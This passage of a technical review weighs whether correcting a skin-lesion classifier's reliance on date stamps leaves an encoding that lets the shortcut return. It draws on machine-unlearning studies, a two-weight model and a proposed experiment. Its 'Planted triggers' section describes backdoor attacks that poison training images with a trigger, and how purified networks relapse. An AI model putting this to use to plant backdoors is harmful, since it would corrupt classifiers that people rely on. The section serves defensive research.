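People who see a remaining encoding as a risk expect the model to change again after the correction. They think developers should judge a correction by how the model will behave after that next change, as well as by how it behaves now.

After Deep Feature Reweighting, the encoder still represents the stamp. If someone trains the model on photographs in which stamps tend to appear with melanoma, the shortcut can return through changes to the last layer alone.

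Those photographs are likely to exist. The date stamps were correlated with melanoma because of how the clinics work, and correcting the model doesn't change that. If the specialist clinic's camera still prints the date, next year's photographs will have the same correlation. The people who retrain the model may also not know about the correction, and a test of whether the model they received relied on the stamps would have found no problem.

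The problem is larger when many teams share an encoder. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines encoders trained without labels, which developers use as a base for many classifiers. It finds that these encoders also often depend on the wrong parts of the input, and warns that many downstream tasks, including medical diagnosis, could inherit the flaw.

### Suppression and deletion in machine unlearning

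The fullest arguments for looking inside the model come from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data without retraining it from scratch. The original motive was European data protection law, which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Researchers often interpret this as covering trained models, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* explains (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

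Most experiments on image classifiers make the network forget a whole class. For example, a network that recognises ten kinds of object has to stop recognising birds but keep its accuracy on the other nine. The usual test checks only the predictions, so the method passes if the network never answers "bird" when shown a bird.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) call this shallow unlearning in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, and use "deep unlearning" for forgetting that reaches the features. One method they tested trains the network on the forgotten class with random labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten class from 94.0% to zero. When they then froze the encoder and trained a new linear head on all ten classes, accuracy on that class rose to 92.5%.

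Applying the same method to the last layer only also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network could change. So a method can pass the usual test whether or not it has changed the encoder. The same is true of a reliance test on the lesion classifier.

However, much of what the new head recovered was not left over from the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues trained another network from scratch without that class, and a new head on its features still reached 77.4%, evidently because features that tell cats from aeroplanes also help to tell birds from both.

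Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, therefore compare every result with a network retrained without the class. They also use random feature vectors instead of real photographs, because labelled photographs of birds could teach the head about birds again. They generate these vectors and pass them through the unlearned network's head. Vectors that the head classifies confidently keep the labels it gives them. Those it is least sure about, which lie near the boundaries between classes, are labelled as the forgotten class. The researchers then train only the head on these vectors. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten experiments that each forgot a different class.

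| Network | Accuracy on the forgotten class after unlearning | After the head update |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% |

The unlearning methods SCRUB, Bad Teacher and DELETE all looked successful when the researchers checked only the predictions. But by the head-update test, SCRUB left almost nothing beyond what a network trained without the class would have, while Bad Teacher and DELETE left nearly everything. The update lowered each network's accuracy on the other classes by about three to four points.

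*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deletion, where the features specific to a class are gone from every layer, from suppression, where the intermediate layers still encode them but the output no longer shows it. To tell the two apart, the researchers manually restore the features and check whether the old answer returns.

They started from ViT-B/16, an image network pretrained on a very large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They applied twelve unlearning methods to make the CIFAR-10 model forget birds and the ImageNette model forget petrol pumps. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the features that were active for the forgotten class and rarely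 for others, 20 for birds and 40 for petrol pumps. As a check, they removed the bird features from the original network, which lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the other classes.

For the restoration itself, they ran each photograph through both the original and the unlearned network and changed the value of each selected feature $j$ in the unlearned one:

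$$g_j' = g_j + \alpha\,(f_j - g_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's value in the original network, $g_j$ is its value in the unlearned one, $g_j'$ is the value that replaces it, and $\alpha$ is 10. The remaining layers of the unlearned network then computed a prediction from the altered activations. The table shows some of the results for birds.

| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
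|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Retraining from the pretrained network | 0.0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| EU-K | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On each dataset, restoration in at least one layer raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% for eight of the twelve unlearning methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress information about the class and don't remove it. They advise developers to verify unlearning layer by layer, and want such audits to be mandatory where privacy is critical.

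Because the restored values come from the original network, a high score shows only that the later layers still turn bird features into the answer "bird". It doesn't show that the unlearned network still produces those features when it sees a bird. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula would restore the original value, but with $\alpha = 10$ it overshoots by nine times the difference between the original and unlearned values. The procedure restored bird recognition almost completely even in the retrained network, whose fine-tuning photographs included no birds. Jang and colleagues attribute this to bird features that survived from pretraining. A control that changed randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change.

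A low score is ambiguous too. EU-K resets layers to fresh values and retrains them without the forgotten class. These layers never learn to respond to bird features, so they will not output "bird" even if the layers below still encode birds perfectly. If an unlearned network's features are identical to the original's, the difference in the formula is zero and the procedure restores nothing. Applied to the features that feed the head, this test would therefore rate a model corrected by Deep Feature Reweighting as safe, although its encoder is unchanged.

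The two tests give opposite results for Bad Teacher. Jang and colleagues could restore almost nothing, whereas the head update that Dehghani and colleagues used recovered the forgotten class almost completely. The networks differ, which may explain part of this, but Jang and colleagues also tested whether the old later layers still respond to the feature, while Dehghani and colleagues tested whether a slightly retrained head can detect it.

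Even in this field, not everyone insists on deletion. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice because true removal often means changing every parameter, may make the model less useful, and is hard to guarantee. Bogen and colleagues add that removing data doesn't guarantee much about outputs either, since a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still draw something that looks like him.

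The legal motive for removing an encoding doesn't apply to the date stamp. If a model still encodes a person who asked a company to delete their data, that may be a harm even if the model never uses the information. An encoded date stamp violates no one's rights, so the case for removing it has to rest on what the model might do later. Lu and Ji, who apply ideas from unlearning to shortcuts, nevertheless call for methods that eliminate the association from a model's internal representations.

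To judge how much removal is enough, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) proposes to certify forgetting only if the unlearned network matches a network retrained without the forgotten data, within a small tolerance, on several measures of its internal features. For the lesion classifier, the reference would be a never-biased network like the one that Rane and colleagues trained, so a correction could meet this standard and still leave as much of the stamp encoded as such a network does.

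### How a kept encoding speeds up relearning

We can check the claim that an encoded artifact makes relearning faster by exact calculation in a model with two weights, though this model leaves out almost everything about a real network. Let $x$ be the artifact, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a weight $u$ and the head multiplies the result by a weight $w$, so the prediction is $w \cdot u \cdot x$. The model's reliance on the artifact is the slope $s = wu$.

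Suppose a developer continues training on new data in which the artifact predicts the label, and the slope that minimises the squared error is 0.8. If training follows the gradient at unit rate, the weights change according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = u\,(0.8 - wu), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = w\,(0.8 - wu)$$

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor, so the encoder and the head each learn the artifact faster when the other already has a large weight on it.

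First take a correction that changed only the head, so that $w = 0$ and $u = 1$, and hold $u$ fixed. The slope is then equal to $w$, and

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 0.8 - w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 0.8\,(1 - e^{-t})$$

The slope reaches 0.4, half its final value, when $e^{-t} = 1/2$, that is, at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.7$. If $u$ can also change, the slope gets there slightly sooner, at $t \approx 0.63$.

Now take a correction that removed the encoding almost completely, leaving $u = w = 0.01$. The two weights start equal and obey the same equation, so they stay equal, and $s = w^2$. Therefore

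$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2w\,\frac{dw}{dt} = 2s\,(0.8 - s)$$

Under this equation, the ratio $s/(0.8 - s)$ grows in proportion to $e^{1.6t}$. It starts at $0.0001/0.7999$, or about 1/8,000, and equals 1 when $s = 0.4$. So the slope reaches 0.4 at $t = \ln(7999)/1.6 \approx 5.6$, about eight times as long as it took when the encoding was kept.

| Time | Slope if the encoding was kept | Slope if it was removed |
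|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A developer who stopped training at time 3 would have a badly biased model in the first case and an almost unbiased one in the second. By time 10 there would be no difference. Removal delays relearning but does not prevent it. The artifact is still in the photographs, so training can build a new path from it to the output.

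Removing the encoding more thoroughly delays the shortcut's return only a little. With starting weights of 0.001, the slope reaches 0.4 at a time of about 8.5, and with 0.0001, at about 11.4. Each tenfold reduction in the starting weights adds about 2.9 units of time, so the delay grows only logarithmically as the weights shrink. If both weights were exactly zero, neither would ever move, but in a network with millions of weights, some other path from the stamp to the output will almost certainly have a small nonzero strength.

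The illustration supports removal most clearly when later training is short, as fine-tuning usually is. It gives no reason to think that removal protects a model through long training on biased data. Its sizes are also arbitrary, and finding out whether the gap between the two cases is large in practice would require experiments that fine-tune corrected networks.

### How prediction error limits the pull

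Both cases assumed that the model had no other way to predict the label. A real classifier also looks at the lesion, and if it already predicts well, training has little reason to change it. The factor $0.8 - wu$ in the equations is the average of the prediction error times the artifact. The same rule holds for an ordinary classifier with a linear head. If $p$ is the predicted probability of melanoma, $y$ is 1 for melanoma and 0 otherwise, and $z_a$ is the feature that carries the artifact, then gradient descent pushes the head's weight on $z_a$ by

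$$\text{average of } (y - p)\,z_a$$

Suppose again that half the photographs have a stamp and that 80% of the stamped ones show melanomas. Let $z_a$ be 1 for a stamped photograph and 0 for any other. Then only stamped photographs contribute to the push, which is half the difference between 80% and the average probability of melanoma that the model gives them.

A good model might give melanomas a probability of 95% and harmless moles 5%. Its average on the stamped photographs is 77%, so the push is 0.015. A poor model that gives them 60% and 40% averages 56%, so the push is 0.12, eight times as strong. The best reply to the argument from future use is that the head can use the encoded stamp in both models, but the good one has little error left for the stamp to reduce. Kirichenko and colleagues found that encoders often learn the proper features well despite a shortcut, so many corrected models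 may be like the good one.

But people tend to retrain a model when it has stopped predicting well. A new camera or a new group of patients raises the error, and training then pushes the model more strongly towards using the stamp. A correction can also raise the error by itself. Deep Feature Reweighting lowered mean accuracy on Waterbirds by about four points, and further training on data with the original group proportions could recover some of that accuracy by making the model use the background again.

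Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give a formula that shows how the error and the correlation combine. They call the features that truly determine the label core features. Let $\lambda$ be the share of examples in which the artifact agrees with the core features, so that 0.5 means no correlation. Let $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ measure how strongly the core features and the artifact push the model's score. With $\phi$ as the function that turns a score into a probability, the average loss is

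$$L = -\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1 - \lambda)\log \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

A corrected model has $\gamma_s = 0$. Differentiating there gives a pull towards the artifact of $(2\lambda - 1)(1 - \phi(\gamma_c))$, the strength of the correlation times the prediction error. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the pull is 0.4 for a model that has learned nothing about the core features, 0.04 for one that gives the right answer a probability of 95%, and 0.008 for one that gives it 99%.

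The pull towards the artifact is weak in a good model, but it is still there when the model doesn't rely on the artifact at all. When the core features contribute nothing, the loss is lowest at $\gamma_s = \log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, or about 2.2 for $\lambda = 0.9$. Minimising Qiu and colleagues' formula over $\gamma_s$ at a fixed, large $\gamma_c$ gives half that value, about 1.1, although they state that the best value falls to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. With a value of 1.1, a model at 95% would, after long enough training on such data, reach about 98% when the artifact agrees with the core features and 86% when it doesn't. On this account, good core features greatly slow the shortcut's return and make it smaller, but do not rule it out.

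### Whether training clears out the artifact by itself

An encoding would be less of a worry if it faded on its own. It might, since the stamp adds little information once a network has learned to judge the lesion. Qiu and colleagues tested this on artificial data, strings of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label was the product of ten of the numbers, and the artifact was the product of four others, which is much easier for a network to learn. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and measured how well a new last layer, fitted to balanced data, could recover the artifact.

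When the correlation was strong, the artifact stayed readable long after the network had learned the core features, even with a penalty on large weights. When $\lambda$ was around 0.6, the artifact faded as the network learned the core features. The neurons had divided into two groups, one for the core features and one for the artifact, and nearly all of the artifact neurons continued to encode it until the end of training. This would explain why retraining the last layer works so well, since a new head can reduce the weights on the artifact neurons without reducing those on the core neurons. It also means that the artifact neurons remain in the network after retraining.

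Prediction error can also favour the shortcut, because whichever feature a network learns first slows its learning of the other. Once a network has learned the artifact, it gets most examples right, so the errors that would drive it to learn the core features shrink. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the gradient towards the core features falls to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its normal size, which is 36% for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 4% for $\lambda = 0.99$.

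LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since proved part of this for a small network trained in the ordinary way. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal, and a third input is the artifact. They show that the network learns the artifact first and exponentially fast. If the share of examples that contradict the artifact shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on those examples also tends to zero, even when there is enough data for the network to have learned the true rule without the artifact. The proof doesn't cover the more realistic case, where the correlation has constant strength. For that case they give evidence, which they call preliminary, that the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the artifact, with separate parts of the network handling each.

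Other results suggest that retention depends on the training method. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Networks trained with Adam learned the core features better on the artificial data that Qiu and colleagues designed, and had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other benchmarks.

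*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) questions whether the artifact neurons are stable. In networks trained with large learning rates on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, a single large update sometimes reset a neuron's growing use of colour. The paper suggests that these resets were caused by misclassified digits whose colour contradicted the label, which are the examples with the largest prediction errors.

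Those experiments all use data that contain the artifact. If a hospital instead kept training the corrected classifier on photographs without stamps, the encoding would largely remain when stamped photographs next appeared. In the two-weight illustration, $x = 0$ makes the gradient on both weights zero, so $u$ stays at 1 however long training lasts. In a real network, other changes to the encoder would disturb the stamp's trace to some degree, but no term in the loss would penalize it.

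## Does the shortcut return faster under further fine-tuning?

Both views accept that a corrected classifier can relearn its shortcut if someone trains it for long enough on photographs in which the stamp predicts melanoma. They disagree about speed. Take a corrected model and a model of the same design that never relied on the stamp, and train both on the same biased photographs. Let $T$ be the number of training steps before worst-group accuracy has fallen by a set amount, say 10 points. People who see a remaining encoding as a risk predict that

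$$T_{\text{corrected}} < T_{\text{never biased}}$$

and that the gap is wide enough to matter in an ordinary round of fine-tuning. If the two numbers are about equal, the corrected model is in no more danger than any other model the hospital might have trained.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both how many fine-tuning steps a corrected classifier takes to relearn a shortcut and how many a never-biased one takes to learn it. Lu and Ji amplify what remains of the association in the features and pass the result to the model's original head, which involves no further training and so gives no step count. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, ran two parts of the comparison separately. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then continued on images in which one class carried a fixed patch. This never-biased model picked up the shortcut,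 with training loss still falling while accuracy on clean images of that class declined. In another, they corrected a network that had learned to depend on a patch, and found that evidence aimed at the error worked better than the same amount of general data. Exposing that corrected network to the patch again would supply the missing measurement. For now, the evidence comes from related problems.

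### Clean images can leave the shortcut in place

Two of the relevant experiments date from 2023, but later researchers still borrow from them. In the first, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, 2023) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning removes a shortcut. They drew a 3-by-3-pixel box on CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the class, so that a network could identify the class from the box alone. They trained ResNet-18 networks on data in which 60% to 90% of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it.

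The box and the photograph were varied separately to see which the networks relied on. The last column of the table shows how often the network chose the box's class when the photograph showed a different one. Guessing would give 10%. The table covers the networks trained with boxes on 60% of the images.

| Correction | No box | Box matches the class | Box in a random place | Follows the box over the photograph |
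|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The fine-tuned networks got about 76% of the box-free images right, so a developer who tested them only on clean images would have missed that they still relied heavily on the box. As in the two-weight example, training on images without the artifact left its path to the output largely intact. Retraining the last layer helped somewhat, but this isn't a fair test of Deep Feature Reweighting. That method's balanced data include the artifact with every label, whereas the new head here was trained only on images without the box.

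Lubana and colleagues explain the failure by the shape of the loss. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. They conjecture that two networks with a ridge of high loss between them must rely on different features. After fine-tuning at small or medium learning rates, the network was still linearly connected to the biased one and still used the box. After fine-tuning at a large learning rate, a ridge separated the two networks, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box. Large learning rates also tend to destroy the useful features, which defeats the purpose of starting from a trained network.

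Connectivity-based fine-tuning deliberately creates the ridge. Its loss has three terms. The first is the usual classification loss on clean images. The second raises the loss, up to a fixed limit, at random points on the line between the network and the biased one. The third pulls together, within each class, the average features of images with and without the box. On CIFAR-10 this made the network nearly insensitive to the box. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the best-case network, trained with 60% boxes, scored 42.7% without the box and 65.0% with a matching one. The paper's description of the resulting representations as completely invariant to the artifact is therefore too strong.

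The ordinary corrections in these experiments never removed the shortcut, so the results provide little direct evidence about whether it would return. A model corrected with clean data alone may still use the shortcut and so have nothing to relearn. The results also suggest why a properly corrected model might relapse quickly. If no ridge of high loss separates it from the biased model, gradient descent can easily move it back.

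### Relearning a skill that fine-tuning had hidden

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did count steps in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, although they studied skills instead of artifacts. In their test, called reverse fine-tuning, they train a model on a task, fine-tune it on something else until it no longer does the first task, and then train it on the first task again to see how quickly it recovers.

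In their main experiment, a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) learned to count how often a letter appears in a string. Most of its training questions were about the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count *b* instead. In some runs, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut by counting *a* and adding one. Finally, they trained it to count *a* again. The control model had first learned to count *b* and was learning to count *a* for the first time.

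If the original training had included many questions about *b*, the model recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. If only one question in a thousand had been about *b*, it needed about 3,000. The control needed 4,500 and succeeded only at the larger of two learning rates. The control therefore needed about 1.5 to 45 times as many steps as the model, depending on the model's original training.

Consistent with this pattern, a linear probe could still decode the count of *a* after fine-tuning in most settings. It did noticeably worse only when the original training had hardly covered *b* and the fine-tuning used the larger learning rate. Recovery of the old skill was also slowest when the original training had hardly covered *b*. With a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" over a skill that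 was still there.

They repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. Some models had learned to write stories with a plot twist, and three kinds of fine-tuning then taught them not to. The control had never been trained on stories with a twist. The table gives the share of stories with a twist as each model learned, or relearned, to write them.

| Starting model | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
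|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Two of the three fine-tuned models were still writing many twists at the start, so they had less to relearn. The fair comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which both start at 12%. The model that had once written twists was ahead after 30 and 300 steps but not after 3,000. The two-weight example also predicts an early advantage that disappears with longer training.

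These percentages are rough. All but one in the full set, which includes a second learning rate, correspond to a whole number of stories out of sixteen. If each is based on sixteen stories, the gap between 56% and 31% is four stories. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

### Planted triggers

The closest work to the missing experiment comes from security research on image classifiers. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network then outputs that class whenever the trigger appears. This deliberately plants a shortcut, and Dreyer and colleagues built their ImageNet timestamp in much the same way. Researchers have developed many methods to "purify" such networks, usually by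 fine-tuning or pruning them with a small set of clean images.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained purified networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. These few were fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 50 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. They did the same to a network that had never been trained on the trigger.

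The backdoor returned in the purified networks within those few epochs. For two of the best purification methods, one based on pruning and the other on fine-tuning, the trigger again worked about 82% and 85% of the time on average, respectively. The network that had never been poisoned hardly changed. This pattern held across datasets, architectures and poisoning rates.

One correction did last. Min and colleagues call it exact purification, in which the developer fine-tunes the network on images that carry the real trigger and the correct labels. These networks resisted the second exposure about as well as the never-poisoned ones. Exact purification also moved the weights further from the backdoored network than the other methods did, along the path connecting the backdoored and purified networks. Min and colleagues then designed a method that pushes the weights in that direction without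 requiring the exact trigger, and it made the backdoor much harder to restore in the purified networks.

They call exact purification impractical because a defender seldom knows the attacker's trigger. A developer who has discovered a date stamp knows what the artifact is and can print it on photographs of both moles and melanomas. The developer of the lesion classifier could therefore use the correction that proved durable in this experiment.

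The experiment probably shows a larger contrast than the hospital would see, because it used so few triggered images that a network with no history could barely begin to learn the trigger. If half of the hospital's photographs have a stamp, a never-biased model will start to learn the shortcut too, and the question becomes how far it lags behind the corrected model.

### Forgotten photographs

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025) that a network can recover forgotten examples without seeing them again. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then applied existing unlearning methods to make it forget 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual photographs, which a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them. Typical photographs would not have tested forgetting, because a network that had never seen them would still classify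 them correctly.

After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten photographs fell to around 50%, near the level of a network retrained from scratch without them. Fine-tuning the unlearned networks on only the photographs they were supposed to keep then raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100% for several methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling. The retrained network's accuracy stayed where it was. The same happened when the forgotten photographs came from all ten classes, and with a larger network and other datasets.

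Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved each network's weights from the original. The networks that relapsed had moved very little, and the ones that resisted better had moved further. They also tested Lubana's connectivity-based fine-tuning, which created a high loss barrier between the old and new networks. It protected less well than maximising the distance between their weights, or than adding random noise to all the weights and repairing the damage with further training. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than the barrier did. The most resistant networks also had the lowest test accuracy.

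Nobody has shown that distance from the original model matters for artifacts as it does for forgotten photographs, and the finding for photographs rests on a comparison of about a dozen methods. If distance does matter for artifacts, a model corrected by Deep Feature Reweighting, which leaves the encoder unchanged, is about as exposed to the shortcut's return as a corrected model can be.

### What a head start could consist of

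A residual encoding is only one possible explanation for these results, and each of the others would change what a developer should do.

The first complication is pretraining. Many image classifiers start from an encoder trained on ImageNet, which is likely to distinguish printed digits well enough for a probe to detect a date stamp before the network has seen any biased photographs. Glocker and colleagues found the same for race in their X-ray study. A never-biased lesion classifier built on such an encoder would therefore start with much the same trace of the stamp as a head-corrected one. Any difference would depend on how much biased training had strengthened that trace. In the two-weight example, with the encoder's weight fixed at $u$, the slope reaches half its final value at time $\ln 2 / u^2$. If biased training doubled the trace, the corrected model would relearn four times as fast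 as the never-biased one. If it strengthened the trace by a tenth, the corrected model would take only about a sixth less time.

Biased training seems to change the lower layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) compared networks trained entirely on skewed data with networks whose upper layers learned from skewed data on top of lower layers trained on clean data. Any extra error that the fully skewed networks make on clean test images must come from their lower layers' exposure to the skew. The skews were watermarks on CIFAR-10, backgrounds on Waterbirds, and a link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the earliest layers contributed most of this extra error, while the deeper layers mainly lost features that the task needs.

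The clean data still contained the watermarks and backgrounds, but paired with images at random. The comparison is good because both sets of lower layers were trained on images with the artifact, but only one was trained on data where it predicted the label. The result suggests that earlier training on biased data leaves the encoder more prone to the shortcut than pretraining alone does. However, the comparison uses error at the end of training, and the skews were extreme (15 in 16 images or 127 in 128), so it doesn't show how many steps sooner the shortcut might return.

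A second possibility is that the head start lies in weights that a probe on the features would miss. The two-weight equations treat the encoder and the head symmetrically, so the shortcut returns exactly as fast whether a correction sets the encoder's weight to zero and leaves the head's at 1, or does the reverse. A probe at that layer finds nothing in the first case and detects the stamp perfectly in the second. Erasing the stamp from the features while keeping a head that still points towards it could therefore produce a model that relearns the shortcut quickly even though the probe finds no trace of the stamp.

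The unlearning experiments hint at this. SCRUB passed the head-update test of Dehghani and colleagues, but Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned SCRUB networks and recovered nearly everything that had been removed. The two results don't contradict each other, because one experiment removed a whole class and the other removed 500 atypical photographs. Still, a network may well pass a test of its features and then regain what was removed when all its layers can change.

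Researchers don't agree on where in the weights such a residue would be. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, took the difference between language models' weights before and after fine-tuning and split it into components ordered by size. Dropping the smallest components cut the gap between groups by up to five times on one benchmark and lowered accuracy by less than two points, which they read as preliminary evidence that the shortcut is in those small components. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, find the unwanted pattern in the largest component. The difference may come from the data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that every fine-tuning example pushes the model in the same unwanted direction, whereas the correlations in most shortcut benchmarks are only partial and might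 leave a weaker trace.

So a readable artifact is neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick return. Exact purification trains a network to classify triggered images correctly, but not to remove the trigger from its features. It would be worth probing these networks for the trigger, because if it is still detectable, they would be examples of an encoding that stays harmless under re-exposure.

The later training can also be designed to prevent the return. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that developers should remove the correlation and leave the feature alone, since the model may need it for legitimate purposes. They first fine-tune normally, take from each weight matrix the main direction of change, described by two unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and throw the fine-tuned model away. Then they fine-tune again from the start, and at each step remove that direction from the gradient $g$:

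$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top$$

In one test, ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts shifted a language model to the right on unrelated political topics. Fine-tuning with the projection more than halved the shift, and the resulting model gave better financial advice. For the lesion classifier with a frozen encoder, the equivalent is to remove the component along the stamp's trace from each update to the head, so that $w \cdot v$ stays at zero. If the encoder also changes, the trace moves and the protection is only approximate. Someone also has to apply the method during the later training, and the hospital may not know that it should.

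The remaining difficulty is that forgetting photographs or a class differs from forgetting a link. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies unlearning to biased image classifiers and includes examples of both. In one, a network forgets the class "bird". In the other, fine-tuning breaks the link between gender and smiling in photographs of faces, and the network must still recognise smiles on everyone.

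The photographs that Siddiqui and colleagues kept contain almost no information about the unusual aeroplanes, so their retrained network could not learn them and stayed at 50%. Biased photographs do contain the link between stamp and melanoma, so the never-biased control would learn the shortcut too, and the contrast is unlikely to be as large as 50% against 100%. A fair test has to compare learning curves, which Siddiqui and colleagues also recommend for unlearning. They define an unlearned network as resistant to relearning if it gains no more from the same data than the retrained network does.

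### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would use small, mostly public networks and datasets. In the simplest version, researchers use lesion photographs and a stamp they can print on any of them, so they have enough test photographs for every combination of stamp and diagnosis. All models start from the same ImageNet encoder.

| Starting model | Has relied on the stamp | Stamp readable before re-exposure |
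|---|---|---|
| Never biased: trained with stamps unrelated to the diagnosis | No | Probably, from pretraining |
| Head-corrected with Deep Feature Reweighting | Yes | Yes, as before the correction |
| Fully retrained on balanced photographs, from the biased weights | Yes | Unknown until measured |
| Biased, then erased | Yes | Not by a linear probe |
| Never biased, then erased | No | Not by a linear probe |

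The full retraining has to start from the biased weights. If it starts from ImageNet weights, as in Lu and Ji's balanced retraining, the result is just another never-biased model. The last row separates the effect of erasing the stamp from the effect of having used it. A second set of runs from random weights would show how much of any head start comes from pretraining.

The researchers then train every model further on photographs in which the stamp predicts melanoma. These photographs should be new, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on images from the original training set restored somewhat more than fine-tuning on unseen ones. The share of photographs in which the stamp agrees with the diagnosis should vary, for example across 60%, 75%, 90% and 99%. The pull towards the stamp is about five times as strong at 99% as at 60% for the same prediction error, by the formula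 adapted from Qiu and colleagues. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests that at 99% all the models may collapse so quickly that their earlier training makes no visible difference. The design should include data with one rare group and data with two, because Delzer and Bender found that uncorrected models tended to do worse when two groups were rare.

The main result is the number of steps until worst-group accuracy falls 10 points below its own starting value. The researchers have to measure this accuracy on test photographs in which the stamp doesn't predict the diagnosis, because otherwise a model that relies on the stamp can still score well. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that the direction of the X-ray beam always matched the diagnosis. Their model scored 97.9% on validation images with the same match and about 40% when they reversed it. The researchers should also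 print stamps on the test photographs and record how much the scores change.

Small procedural choices can decide the outcome. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined a comparison of how well different texts bring back facts that a language model had unlearned. The original comparison ran for one epoch on sets of different sizes, so larger sets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and measured after each one, most of the reported difference disappeared. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss its peak. A comparison of corrected classifiers therefore needs equal steps and frequent measurements. It also needs more than one learning rate, because Jain's control learned the task only at the higher rate.

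If a model is right 80% of the time on its worst group, the standard error is about 1.8 points with 500 test photographs and about 5.3 with 56. With the smaller group, a 10-point fall could easily be noise, so the experiment needs large test groups, several random seeds and a rule that a fall counts only if it lasts for several measurements. If a run never reaches the threshold, the researchers should report its time to threshold as longer than the budget instead of dropping the run.

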